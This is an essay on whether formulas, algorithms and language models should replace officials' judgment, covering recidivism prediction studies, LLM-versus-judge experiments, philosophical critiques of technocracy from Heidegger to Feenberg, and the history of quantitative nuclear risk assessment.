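American courts also use commercial scores. The best known, COMPAS, estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime and can draw on 137 items of information. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared it with untrained people recruited online. The participants read short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, which gave each defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal record. COMPAS was right about 65% of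 the time, and the participants were right about 62% of the time on average. The majority vote of each group of 20 participants was right about 67% of the time.

The result counts mainly against complicated algorithms, though it is often cited against algorithms in general. Dressel and Farid also built an equation from only two factors, age and number of previous convictions, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS, as Dawes would have expected. The success of the majority vote also fits the theory of noise, since individual errors partly cancel out when people vote. None of the methods predicted reoffending well. About 45% of the defendants in the wider Florida data reoffended within two years, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time.

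Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem replied in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). They repeated the experiment and got similar results, but pointed out that its design had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants saw a handful of relevant facts instead of a long file, and they learned after every answer whether they had been right, whereas judges rarely get such prompt feedback. When Lin and colleagues removed the feedback or added more information, the algorithms generally did better than the people. Neither experiment tested judges, but the conditions in the reply were closer to those in which judges work.

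In the Fragile Families Challenge, Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested how much prediction improves with more data and better methods. They gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that the best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and only about 5% in the other four outcomes. These models were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables chosen by an expert.

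The challenge did not include human forecasters, so its results are not evidence that social workers would have done better. Dawes had answered a similar complaint in the 1970s. A dean dismissed a formula whose predictions correlated at 0.4 with later faculty ratings, although his admissions committee's judgments correlated at only 0.2. Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that nobody had shown the other 84% to be predictable.

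His reply works well for university admissions, where a department has to fill a fixed number of places, but less well where an institution can decline to act on predictions. A child protection office does not have to investigate a fixed share of families each year because of what they might do. If its best formula is barely better than chance and its caseworkers are worse, the office has reason to distrust both, and perhaps to wait for evidence that a child has come to harm or is in immediate danger.

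### Language models and judges

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a case file in ordinary prose, so nobody has to code the facts first. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and which side precedent favoured. Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions and precedent had little effect, while GPT-4o followed precedent and was not affected by sympathy.

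In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a car accident dispute that 61 federal judges had considered. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

The second result resembles the older victories of formulas over experts, but it uses a different standard of success. Researchers can check whether a defendant appeared in court, whereas in the accident case "correct" means following the legal rule. If a judge departed from the rule because it would have produced an unjust result, counting this as an error assumes that judges should never do so. Lawyers have long disagreed about that, and the model's higher score does not resolve the disagreement. The experiments also used files that researchers had prepared, so they did not test whether a model can find out what happened or tell when a witness is lying.

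### What accuracy can justify

Dawes thought the evidence mattered morally. He once overheard a woman complain that a university had rejected her on mere numbers, without an interview. He argued that the university would not have learned what she was like from an interview either, and that a grade average summarises years of work. He said that using a less accurate method because it feels more humane is "cheating the people we serve". He also noted that admitting one applicant with a low score for a special talent means rejecting somebody with a higher score, whose talents nobody has looked for.

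This is a good argument if the university has chosen the right outcome to predict. Dawes would have liked to predict long-term professional fulfilment, but that would take decades to observe and nobody had defined it precisely. The studies used grades and faculty ratings because those were available. A formula that predicts grades better than a committee does is better at selecting people who get good grades, but the committee may have wanted something else.

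*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, criticises the use of machine learning to predict what individuals will do and to make decisions about them on that basis. One objection is that the data often measure something other than what the institution cares about. The COMPAS risk score, for example, is usually tested against new arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Another objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A defendant who is likely to miss court may need a reminder or a lift more than detention, and a risk score does not compare these options.

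Some of these objections also apply to human officials, since a judge who reads an arrest record relies on the same police data. Wang and colleagues are disputing the claim that accuracy makes a system legitimate, and their objections to it are strong even if judges share the faults. The objections are a weaker reason to prefer judges, because that case would require showing that judges correct for the faults more often than a formula does.

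Dawes described a way to keep the choice of outcome separate from the prediction. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, which they said were better at stopping an attacker. Civil liberties groups objected that these caused worse injuries. Each side brought its own ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and the policymakers said it should stop an attacker, avoid causing serious injury and protect bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each of these three considerations without deciding how much each should count.

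The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The highest-scoring bullet was more effective than the standard one and less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. Denver was lucky that such a bullet existed. If greater stopping power had always meant worse injuries, the choice would have depended on the weights, and no ballistics test could have shown whether equal weights were right.

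A New York bail reform that took effect in January 2020 required courts to release most people charged with nonviolent offences without bail, whatever their predicted risk. Yale Scientific cites an estimate that the reform could reduce the number of people in pretrial detention by 43%, close to the largest reduction that Kleinberg and colleagues had estimated for their algorithm. The algorithm was meant to achieve this without increasing missed court dates, but the reform gave no such assurance. Dressel supported the reform because she thinks nobody should lose their liberty before a fair trial over a predicted risk, however accurate the prediction.

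## Philosophers against technocracy, 1954 to 1999

In 1954, the year of Meehl's book, the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul each published a critique of modern technology. Their objections, like Dressel's, did not depend on how good a prediction is. Both accepted that calculation works but worried about what becomes of people who rely on it for everything. Later writers turned this worry into a political question about who governs when experts treat public choices as technical problems.

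Most of these philosophers wrote before computers made many decisions about individuals, and none of them tested their claims by experiment. Their moral arguments do not need such tests, but their explanations of why institutions delegate judgment do need evidence. Much of that evidence comes from historians and psychologists who studied engineers, actuaries and parole boards.

### Heidegger on nature and people as stock

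In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger argues that technology affects what people take things to be. He accepts the common view that technology is a human activity and a means to an end, even in the case of a power station, but thinks it misses this effect. The owner of an old windmill uses the wind when it blows, whereas a mining company sees a valley as a coal deposit and stockpiles the coal it digs out until a factory needs heat. Similarly, the engineers of a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine treat the river as a supplier of water pressure, while the old wooden bridge left it as it was.

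Heidegger calls things "standing-reserve" when people see them as stock that must stay ready for use, and he calls this way of seeing "Enframing". An airliner on a runway is standing-reserve because it is there only to be available for transport. He thinks people come close to being mere stock but never become it, since they also order other things as stock. His examples are the phrase "human resources" and a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now serves the demand for paper, whether he knows it or not. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) adds the example of holidays that people take to "recharge" so that they can work harder afterwards.

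His argument has four premises:

1. Every kind of technology goes with a way of seeing what things are.
2. Modern technology goes with seeing them as stock that people can order, store and use.
3. To see things as stock is to identify them by calculation.
4. This way of seeing drives out the others and hides the fact that others are possible.

Heidegger concludes that people are in danger of mistaking calculation for the whole of thought. He said this most directly in a 1955 speech in his home town, where he contrasted calculative with meditative thinking and warned that people might one day practise only the calculative kind.

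A system's accuracy does not answer this argument. Heidegger grants that treating nature as a set of calculable forces "can indeed permit correct determinations", but he thinks they can distract people from a deeper truth. A judge who relied on a very good predictor of missed court dates might still stop noticing anything about defendants except their chance of missing court. But a judge who uses her own experience to sort defendants by risk sees them in much the same way. If Heidegger is right, giving the decision back to her would change little, so his argument provides no special reason to prefer officials to machines.

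The premise that all modern technology has a single essence is hard to defend. Farmers stored grain for later use long before they had engines, and a hospice can use modern drugs and monitors without treating a dying patient as stock. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg complained that Heidegger's account is too abstract to distinguish electricity from atomic bombs. Heidegger would answer that peasants once took care of the soil, whereas the modern food industry exploits it. But two farmers with the same tractor can differ in the same way, so the difference is in how people farm.

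Heidegger also protects the claim from historical evidence. Modern physics began in the seventeenth century and powered machinery spread only in the late eighteenth, which suggests that the science came first and made the technology possible. He accepts these dates but argues that the essence of technology was already present in physics and is therefore "historically earlier". If being earlier in this sense doesn't depend on dates, no date can be evidence against his claim.

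Heidegger says little in the essay about why an institution would start to measure harm. He writes that "regulating and securing" become the chief features of modern technology, but he means securing a supply, such as electricity, rather than protecting the public. A more modest claim worth keeping is that people who work with a measure for long enough may stop noticing what it leaves out. Researchers could test that, for example by asking food inspectors to describe the same kitchens before and after a year of working from scores.

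### Ellul on the one best means

Ellul's subject is technique, which covers much more than machinery. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* quotes his definition of it as "the totality of methods, rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. The sociologist Robert Merton, in a foreword reproduced in The Anarchist Library's *Jacques Ellul*, describes it more simply as any set of standardised means for reaching a result chosen in advance. Burgess's parole formula would count as technique, although he needed no computer to apply it.

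The argument of Ellul (1954), in *The Technological Society*, runs roughly as follows:

1. In every field, people now look for the most efficient means to their ends.
2. Where they can measure efficiency, the measurement settles which means is best, and choosing another looks irrational.
3. Each new technique creates problems that only a further technique can solve.
4. Techniques therefore spread and connect until they cover the whole of social life.

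Ellul concludes that people no longer really choose. Someone who compares two methods only records which gave the better result, and Ellul remarks that a machine could do the same. Suppose a parole board tests two formulas and finds that one is right in 72% of cases and the other in 74%. If accuracy is all that counts, the board must take the second formula and its members add nothing to the decision, so on this view they have given up their judgment even before a computer is involved.

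Ellul argues that police who want to be certain of catching criminals have to watch everybody, because they cannot know in advance who will offend. Nobody need intend oppression, and the best methods are the ones people hardly feel. Safety is a reasonable aim, but pursuing it can lead to surveillance of everyone if no other aim counts. Usually other aims do count. Legislators who vote to require a warrant before police search a house deliberately make the police less efficient. They are choosing between ends, which Ellul thinks people have largely stopped doing.

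The comparisons of formulas with experts are also evidence against Ellul's view. If efficiency determined which methods institutions use, universities would have adopted the formulas soon after Meehl showed how well they did, yet Dawes could find few that had done so by the 1970s. French state engineers likewise had Dupuit's measure of benefits for decades without giving up their discretion. Ellul could reply that these institutions were merely slow, but a theory that allows for such long delays predicts nothing about any particular office.

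His premise about problems that call for further techniques is more plausible if it describes a pressure that people can resist. Cars cause accidents, which lead to insurance tables. A scoring system introduces errors in the data, and an office may buy software to find them. But people could instead drive less or stop using the score.

### Whether Heidegger and Ellul are determinists

Critics often call Heidegger and Ellul technological determinists, meaning that in their accounts technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Both rejected the label. Heidegger writes that the way things appear to people in an age is "never a fate that compels", and he advises against both pushing on blindly with technology and cursing it as the work of the devil. Ellul writes in a foreword to the American edition of his book that events would follow the course he described if people gave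 up responsibility for their values and tried only to adapt.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) defends Ellul on this point in *Autonomous Technology*. He notes that people in Ellul's account still desire, think and decide at every step, although adapting to technique has corrupted how they do so. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) adds that the system is not closed. He dismisses the computer-ruled society in Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* as myth.

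Heidegger's denial of determinism is less convincing. He also holds that people do not control how things appear to them, and he writes in *The Turning* (1962) that technology only seems to be a means in human hands. He leaves people free to reflect on Enframing but describes no law, vote or institution that could change it. For an agency deciding whether to adopt a binding score, this view differs little from determinism.

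We can test Ellul's conditional claim by looking for institutions where people did not adapt. The British actuaries and Boston's food inspectors are examples, and they suggest that what happens depends on the standing and interests of the people involved. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books similarly criticized Emmanuel Mesthene, a much more optimistic writer on technology, for treating technology as an abstract determining force and neglecting the social groups that develop and use it. The same criticism applies to Ellul. An account of the Army Corps of Engineers that mentioned only the search for efficient methods would leave out the rivals whose attacks made the Corps tighten its rules.

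### Arendt on rule by nobody

In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt adds bureaucracy to the older forms of government, which were classified by whether one person, a few or many ruled. In a bureaucracy, an intricate system of offices governs and citizens can hold no one responsible. Arendt calls this rule by nobody. She argues that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, rule by nobody is its most tyrannical form, because no one can be asked to answer for its decisions.

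The argument depends heavily on that definition of tyranny. The definition leaves out cruelty, so a mild and generous bureaucracy counts as a worse tyranny than a murderous dictator whose name everybody knows. But the premise about answering for decisions can hold even if the ranking is wrong. A claimant's payment might stop because of a score. The caseworker blames the software, the programmer says she followed the ministry's policy, and the minister has never heard of the case. Each of them may be telling the truth, yet nobody can explain to the claimant why the office treated her as it did, and nobody has to put it right.

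Porter's history complicates this, because outsiders often demanded rules to hold officials accountable. The railway companies wanted figures they could check, which a published formula can supply, whereas Arendt wants a person who must answer for the decision. An agency that replaces an official's hunch with a published formula may therefore become easier to check but leave claimants with fewer people to question. A city council that chose the threshold in public and had to defend it at elections would answer for the policy, but not for its application to an unusual case.

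Arendt did not think that office-holders could escape responsibility by describing themselves as parts of a machine. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps, made this kind of defence at his trial in 1961. In her report on the trial, Arendt replied that a court turns a cog back into a human being. On this view, people can end rule by nobody by deciding who must answer for its decisions, so it is a poor example of something technology makes inevitable.

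Arendt took her account of judgment from Immanuel Kant, who wrote about how we can judge a particular thing without a rule to apply. She argued that political judgment works in the same way, and that it becomes sounder as a person considers the matter from more standpoints. In a lecture in the 1960s, she imagined looking at a slum dwelling and asking how she would feel if she had to live there. She has to make up her own mind while considering other people's standpoints, so her answer need not match the majority view or that of the residents, who may have learned from years of hardship to expect nothing better.

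Judgment as Arendt describes it requires imagining other people's positions as well as weighing the particulars of a case. A formula can give weight to the interests of absent people if its designers thought of them. An official who judges in Arendt's way can also notice somebody the designers missed, such as a child who lives behind a restaurant's kitchen. If this kind of judgment is what makes a public decision acceptable, binding officials to a score removes that basis for acceptance, however accurate the score is.

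Arendt describes how people ought to judge, not how officials usually do. An overworked caseworker may never imagine the claimant's position. The bail studies did not measure whether judges considered other standpoints, so they neither support nor refute her. They show, however, that irrelevant details affect real decisions. Her argument therefore counts against replacing good judgment with a rule, but it is a much weaker defence of how officials judge now.

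Smuha (2022), in *The human condition in an algorithmized world*, applies the work of Arendt and the philosophers Franz Rosenzweig and Emmanuel Levinas to artificial intelligence. She argues that organisations can use AI systems in ways that weaken people's sense of judgment and accountability, as totalitarian governments did. She presents this parallel as a hypothesis, and it is a loose one, because totalitarian governments set out to destroy their citizens' independence, unlike a welfare office that buys software to save money.

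### Marcuse on domination through technical reason

Heidegger and Ellul say little about who benefits, which was Herbert Marcuse's first question. Marcuse belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who drew on Marx, and he had moved to the United States in the 1930s. His *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) starts from the fact that rich industrial societies give most people a comfortable life. He argues that these societies also shape people's needs to match what the economy produces. People then judge their institutions by how well they meet those needs, and find them reasonable. Anyone who objects to the whole arrangement seems unreasonable, because it plainly works.

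Marcuse replies that such a society is "irrational as a whole", because it keeps peace through the threat of war and depends on holding back people's free development. From this he concludes that technical reason is a means of domination. Its standards appear neutral but favour the arrangement that produced them. For example, a welfare office might judge a scoring system by how much fraud it finds per pound spent. The system may do very well on that test while nobody asks why benefits are so low, or why the office does not look as hard for people who receive less than they are legally entitled to.

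It is unclear how Marcuse can know that people's needs are not really their own. When people say they want cars and televisions, a philosopher who calls these needs false seems to claim an expert's authority over them, which is what critics of technocracy object to. Winner later improved the argument by accepting that the needs are real to those who feel them and arguing only that advertisers and large organisations have done much to create them.

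Marcuse also came to believe that domination was built into science and technology themselves, and that a free society might develop different ones. According to an editor's note to Marcuse (1941), at that time he still regarded technique as politically neutral and thought that democratic reform could put it to progressive uses. The later view has found few followers, partly because he never explained what a different physics would look like. His point about the welfare office does not depend on that view, because the same statistics could be used to look for underpayments, and whoever controls the budget chooses what to look for.

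### Habermas on technical and practical questions

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) belonged to the Frankfurt School's second generation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he publicly challenged Heidegger after the 1953 reissue of Heidegger's lectures from 1935, when the Nazis were in power. Habermas also disagreed with Marcuse, because he thought that any society needs to control nature and saw no reason to expect another kind of science to do it. He thought the mistake was to apply technical thinking to matters that people should settle by talking to one another.

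Habermas (1968), in *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*, a lecture he gave in Yugoslavia, separates two kinds of question. A technical question asks which means will best achieve a given goal. A practical question asks which norms people should accept for their life together. An engineer can work out how high a levee must be to hold back a certain flood. Whether a town should give up its riverside, so that farms downstream stay dry, is a practical question. His argument then runs:

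1. Since the late nineteenth century, governments have had to step in repeatedly to keep capitalist economies stable.
2. They justify their power by promising security and growth, so politics becomes the "prevention of system-endangering risks".
3. Preventing such risks is a technical task, and governments can carry it out without public discussion.
4. Public discussion could call the goals themselves into question, so governments that depend on those goals need a passive public.
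5. Science and technology make this passivity seem reasonable, because social development appears to follow from technical progress.

He concludes that practical questions disappear from politics and that elections offer little more than a choice between teams of leaders. He argues that experts displace public argument because risks have to be prevented, which brings him closer to the causal claim than any other philosopher discussed here. But by risks he means threats to the economic system. Extending the argument to food poisoning or floods would require a reason to think they have the same effect, and he gives none in the lecture.

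Habermas was replying to people who welcomed the change. The editor of the lecture names Hans Freyer, Helmut Schelsky and Arnold Gehlen, German writers of the 1960s. The introduction to Honneth's *The Critique of Power* describes their "technocracy thesis" as a largely conservative view that approved of the spread of scientific reason and technocratic rule. Habermas partly agreed with their description of what was happening, but he denied that technical progress made it necessary. He called belief in that necessity a false consciousness that concealed social interests.

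In another essay from the 1960s, he set out three models of how experts and politicians can work together. The table describes what each group does in each model.

| Model | Experts | Politicians | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisionistic | Advise on means | Choose the goals, as a matter of will that argument cannot settle | Chooses the politicians |
| Technocratic | Work out what has to be done | Carry it out, and decide only where knowledge runs out | Approves the leaders |
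| Pragmatistic | Show what is possible and learn what people need | Revise goals in the light of what is possible | Debates both goals and means |

The three models would set the threshold for a food inspection differently. In the decisionistic model, a statistician estimates the probability that a kitchen is dangerous, and a minister simply decides how many times worse a missed harm is than a needless visit. In the technocratic model, the statistician supplies that ratio as well. In the pragmatistic model, which Habermas preferred, the statistician explains how many needless visits each ratio would cause, and restaurant owners and customers argue about whether that is acceptable. They might also decide that the agency should estimate something else, such as the danger to elderly customers. *Science for policy and the scientification of politics* points to a weakness in this model, the difficulty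 of translating between experts and everyone else.

The dispute over the Denver police's bullets shows that people can sometimes separate technical from practical questions. It was not fully pragmatistic, though, because the policymakers never settled the weights by argument. The models also have some use in research, as in Sager's (2007) study of alcohol-prevention policy in the Swiss cantons, *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*.

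The claim that technical language removes a question from public argument is partly true. Hoppe (1999), in *Policy analysis, science and politics*, describes how American universities set up schools of public policy when the Kennedy and Johnson administrations wanted more analysts. The political scientist Harold Lasswell, usually regarded as the field's founder, had meant it to strengthen democratic debate. According to Hoppe, its purpose became technocratic in practice, because analysts tried to replace the ordinary knowledge of politicians and citizens with scientific knowledge. Critics complained that methods such as cost-benefit analysis disguised political assumptions as technical details.

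But politics returned. Hoppe reports that by about 1980 analysts publicly doubted whether they had added much to ordinary knowledge, and that many studies of controversies found scientific advisers behaving like other self-interested participants. When both sides of a dispute hire experts, the argument continues in technical terms. *Technocratic Theory* finds a similar change among theorists, some of whom now expect experts to make politics more technical rather than end it. The hearings about the Corps's dams fit this description. The railways could afford to argue about interest rates and traffic forecasts, but a family whose farm would be flooded by the planned reservoir probably could not. Habermas's claim still holds in the sense that technical language limits who can take part.

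Porter argues that distrust of officials leads to strict numerical rules. *The Technocrat's Dilemma*, published in The New Atlantis, argues that rule by experts contributes to distrust of science, and cites Habermas on the barrier that technocracy puts between the public and those who govern. If both are right, an agency could adopt a formula because the public distrusts its officials, find that the public distrusts the formula too, and respond with a stricter one. This would help explain why measurement spreads, but neither work documents an agency going through the whole cycle.

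### Winner on ends that change to fit the means

Winner published his book a year after the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain judgments. Winner thinks large organisations often reverse the usual relation between goals and tools, in which someone chooses a tool to meet a goal, uses it and compares the result with the goal. He calls this "reverse adaptation", which he defines as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

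Winner grants that people create every technical system to serve some purpose of their own. But he argues that a large system, such as an electricity network or a space agency, runs well only if its managers can plan far ahead, which is difficult when outsiders can change its purpose at will. The managers often have enough money, information and political influence to affect what outsiders want. Winner concludes that they will sometimes change the purpose to suit the system. His examples include NASA, which looked for new missions after the Moon landings to keep its organisation together, and power companies that advertised luxury appliances while warning of an energy crisis.

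Measurement can have the same effect without any manager intending it. Every measuring technique misses some things, and people adapt to what it picks up. Winner's example is the American college entrance examination. A computer could score only multiple-choice answers, so students practised those, and teachers told the examiners that schools would not value writing if the test left it out. Schools that had wanted to educate students ended up working for high scores. Winner lists safety among the general aims that people come to define by the available instruments. A health department that set out to prevent food poisoning could similarly come to want fewer recorded violations, even if inspectors achieved this by spending their time on faults that are easy to count.

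This version avoids most of the charge of determinism. Winner says that his patterns are not universal, and that nobody in this tradition believes technology has become completely separate from human motives. A researcher could also test his claim. It would support his claim if the department's stated aims shifted towards what a measure could detect after the department adopted it, and count against his claim if the aims stayed the same and staff replaced the measure when it failed to serve them.

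His cases do not always show that technology was responsible. NASA's managers wanted to keep their jobs and budgets, and the head of a theatre or a church might do the same. He also asserts that needs are now deliberately shaped much more than in any earlier period, but he does not measure this. The examination is better evidence, because the format of the test explains why writing suffered when other subjects did not. But people made the test and could change it, so the case is evidence that a measure can narrow a goal. It is not evidence that officials lose the power to override a machine.

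Winner's warning most relevant to public safety is that an organisation may have a near monopoly of information about a threat or shortage that justifies its growth. He accuses the US Department of Defense of producing intelligence about a "gap" whenever Congress lost interest in new weapons. An agency that runs a fraud-detection system is in a similar position if it alone holds the data on how much fraud there is. Outsiders can see that the system finds suspicious cases, but they cannot tell whether a simpler method would have found them too. The remedy, which requires no general theory of technology, is to publish the data or let somebody else collect it.

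### Feenberg's reply

Andrew Feenberg studied under Marcuse and shared his concern with power, but he rejected the idea that technology has a fixed essence. In *Questioning Technology* (1999) he argues that engineers can usually design a working device in more than one way. Efficiency cannot decide between the designs until somebody has decided which costs and benefits count. Those with power tend to make that decision, and later engineers inherit the result as if it were a purely technical standard. If the standard came from a social choice, people left out of that choice can contest it and get the design changed.

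His best-known example is the exploding boilers on American steamboats, which killed or injured more than 5,000 people between 1816, when reformers first proposed regulation, and 1852, when it took effect. Shipowners objected to the cost of safer boilers and pointed out that passengers kept buying tickets. After Congress required changes such as thicker walls and safety valves, accidents fell sharply. Engineers could have built safer boilers earlier, but the standard for a good boiler depended on how much safety the public was prepared to insist on.

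Users can also change a technology directly. In the 1980s the French telephone company gave millions of households a small terminal called Minitel, intended mainly as a source of information. Users turned it into a way to message one another, and the company adapted the service. Feenberg's *Mediation is Message* describes this kind of politics, in which ordinary people intervene to change the design of technical systems.

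These cases refute the claim that technology always imposes its own goals. They also reveal Heidegger and Ellul's assumption that once people start measuring, the technique determines what they measure and what rule they follow. A welfare office could train a model to find either people who are missing out on benefits or people who claim too much. Habermas is open to the same criticism if he treats all technical questions as neutral. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, draws on Feenberg and Winner to argue for a critical theory that does not see technology as a mere instrument.

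A design may be unlikely to change even when change is possible. The steamboat reform took 36 years, although the harm was obvious and the victims had families who could vote. Someone who loses a benefit because of a score may not know that the score exists, and may never meet the others who lost theirs. *Critical Constructivism*, a later defence of this approach, argues that capitalist power over technical development has played a large part in the climate crisis and in threats to liberty from information technology. In Feenberg's view, whether the public gains control depends on political conditions, which researchers can study, rather than on the nature of technology.

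Democratic design would not answer every objection either. Suppose a city debates the harm of each kind of error for a year, votes on a threshold and forbids officials to depart from it. This would meet most of Habermas's and Feenberg's objections to technocracy, because the public would have argued about the ends and chosen the rule. But if a claimant's circumstances were ones nobody had foreseen, no official would have the power to consider them. Arendt's objection would apply to that case just as it would if experts had chosen the threshold in private.

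## Risk becomes a number: nuclear power, regulation and finance, 1967 to 2008

Congress could prescribe thicker boilers for steamboats because engineers had learned from decades of explosions what went wrong, but nuclear engineers could not wait to learn from accidents. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, at first assessed sites by imagining a "maximum credible accident", the worst one its experts thought worth considering. Oak Ridge National Laboratory welcomed an early guide to this method because outsiders would have less to guess, but warned that strict criteria might discourage safer designs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975.

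Somebody still had to judge which accidents were credible. From the late 1960s, engineers tried to replace that judgment with estimates of how often each accident would happen.

### How much risk is acceptable

In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a line on a graph showing the highest acceptable frequency for a reactor accident of each size. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, explain that he measured size by how much radioactive iodine escaped, in curies. Both axes were logarithmic and the line had a slope of −1.5, so that

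f = kC^(−1.5),

where f is the highest acceptable frequency, C is the release and k is a constant. Suppose the line allows a release of 1,000 curies once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation. It then allows the following:

| Release (curies) | Highest acceptable frequency per year | Average release per year (curies) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 31,600 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.10 |

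With a slope of −1, the last column would stay at 1.00. Farmer's line is steeper, so it counts one large accident as worse than ten small ones that release the same total. Later British papers changed the slope to −1, which removed this extra caution. No measurement of reactors could show which slope was right. The line also ignored how many people lived nearby, although Beattie (1975) suggested that even the most exposed person would face a negligible risk from a reactor that met it.

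Some regulators limited how far they would trust such calculations. Under a Canadian proposal of 1978, a company could not claim that its safety systems would be unavailable less often than one time in 1,000, however low its own estimate.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to infer the acceptable level of risk from what people already did. A regulator could then set a limit for power stations without asking for the public's opinion. His *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) compared activities by deaths per hour of exposure and by yearly benefit to each participant. Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria* summarises his best-known conclusion, that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them.

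Griesmeyer and Okrent reply that this inference needs two assumptions that are not generally true: that people accepted past risks and will accept similar ones in future, and that they understood those risks. A town may live with a dangerous factory because its residents do not know the danger, or because the owners have more political power. Starr's method would then make an old injustice a standard for new projects.

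### The Reactor Safety Study

According to the NRC's history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), AEC officials wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely, but until the late 1960s they lacked usable data and an accepted method. In 1972 they recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wellock (2021) notes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that a modern reactor had thousands of safety components. Rasmussen's team used fault trees, which, according to Nuclear News, Bell Labs had created in 1962 for the American missile programme. Early users of fault trees had too little data to do much more than compare one design with another.

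A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor's emergency cooling fails if its power supply fails or if both of its pumps fail. The power supply fails one time in 1,000 and each pump one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The chance that the cooling fails is then

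1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0011.

An event tree works forward from an initial fault. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the cooling then fails with a probability of 0.0011, the core melts in this way about once in 900,000 years.

The method lets engineers estimate the failure rate of a system that has never failed, but the estimate depends heavily on whether the parts fail independently. Suppose each pump still fails one time in 100, but one in ten of those failures comes from a mistake that disables both pumps, such as a worker leaving two valves shut. The chance that both fail is then 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.0011, eleven times what it would be if they failed independently. The chance that the whole cooling system fails nearly doubles, to 0.0021.

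The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years and cost about four million dollars. It put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The team used a large computer to calculate the health effects of 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. It estimated that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people, and that an accident at one of those plants that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor strike that did so.

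Experience could not confirm estimates as low as these. Commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. But if each reactor had a 1.5% chance of melting its core every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no core melts in that time. The record therefore gave good reason to believe only that the yearly chance was below about 1.5%. The study's estimate was 300 times lower, and the difference came from the model. Griesmeyer and Okrent report that Bowen, a British writer, thought people would struggle to tell after a large accident whether they had been unlucky or had trusted a bad analysis.

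The comparison with other disasters also counted only deaths soon after an accident. By the study's figures, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year would kill fewer than ten people quickly but cause about 170 extra cancers a year, or about 5,000 in total if that rate lasted thirty years. The study left these cancers out because it had no similar figures for other disasters.

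Rasmussen's team expressly declined to say whether the risk was acceptable, and thought a broader part of society should decide. But telling readers that reactors were no more dangerous than meteors strongly implied that the risk was acceptable.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, especially its executive summary, the NRC asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) considered the method sound and wanted the agency to use it more. They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study's team had understated the uncertainty.

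The study's estimates could be too low because it handled shared causes of failure poorly, and too high because it could not count people's ability to improvise. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* quotes an account of operators at an American plant who broke a "no running" rule to reach locked pump rooms and restart the pumps by hand. The chance that an operator will improvise is much harder to include in a fault tree than the chance that he will make a mistake.

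Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that no list of possible accidents can be complete. Where data were missing, they allowed experts to supply their own probabilities, so the result depended partly on judgment, even though the steps that followed were arithmetic. They called the report "inscrutable" because readers could not follow its calculations from start to finish. Numbers that outsiders could not check gave the agency little of the protection that Porter describes.

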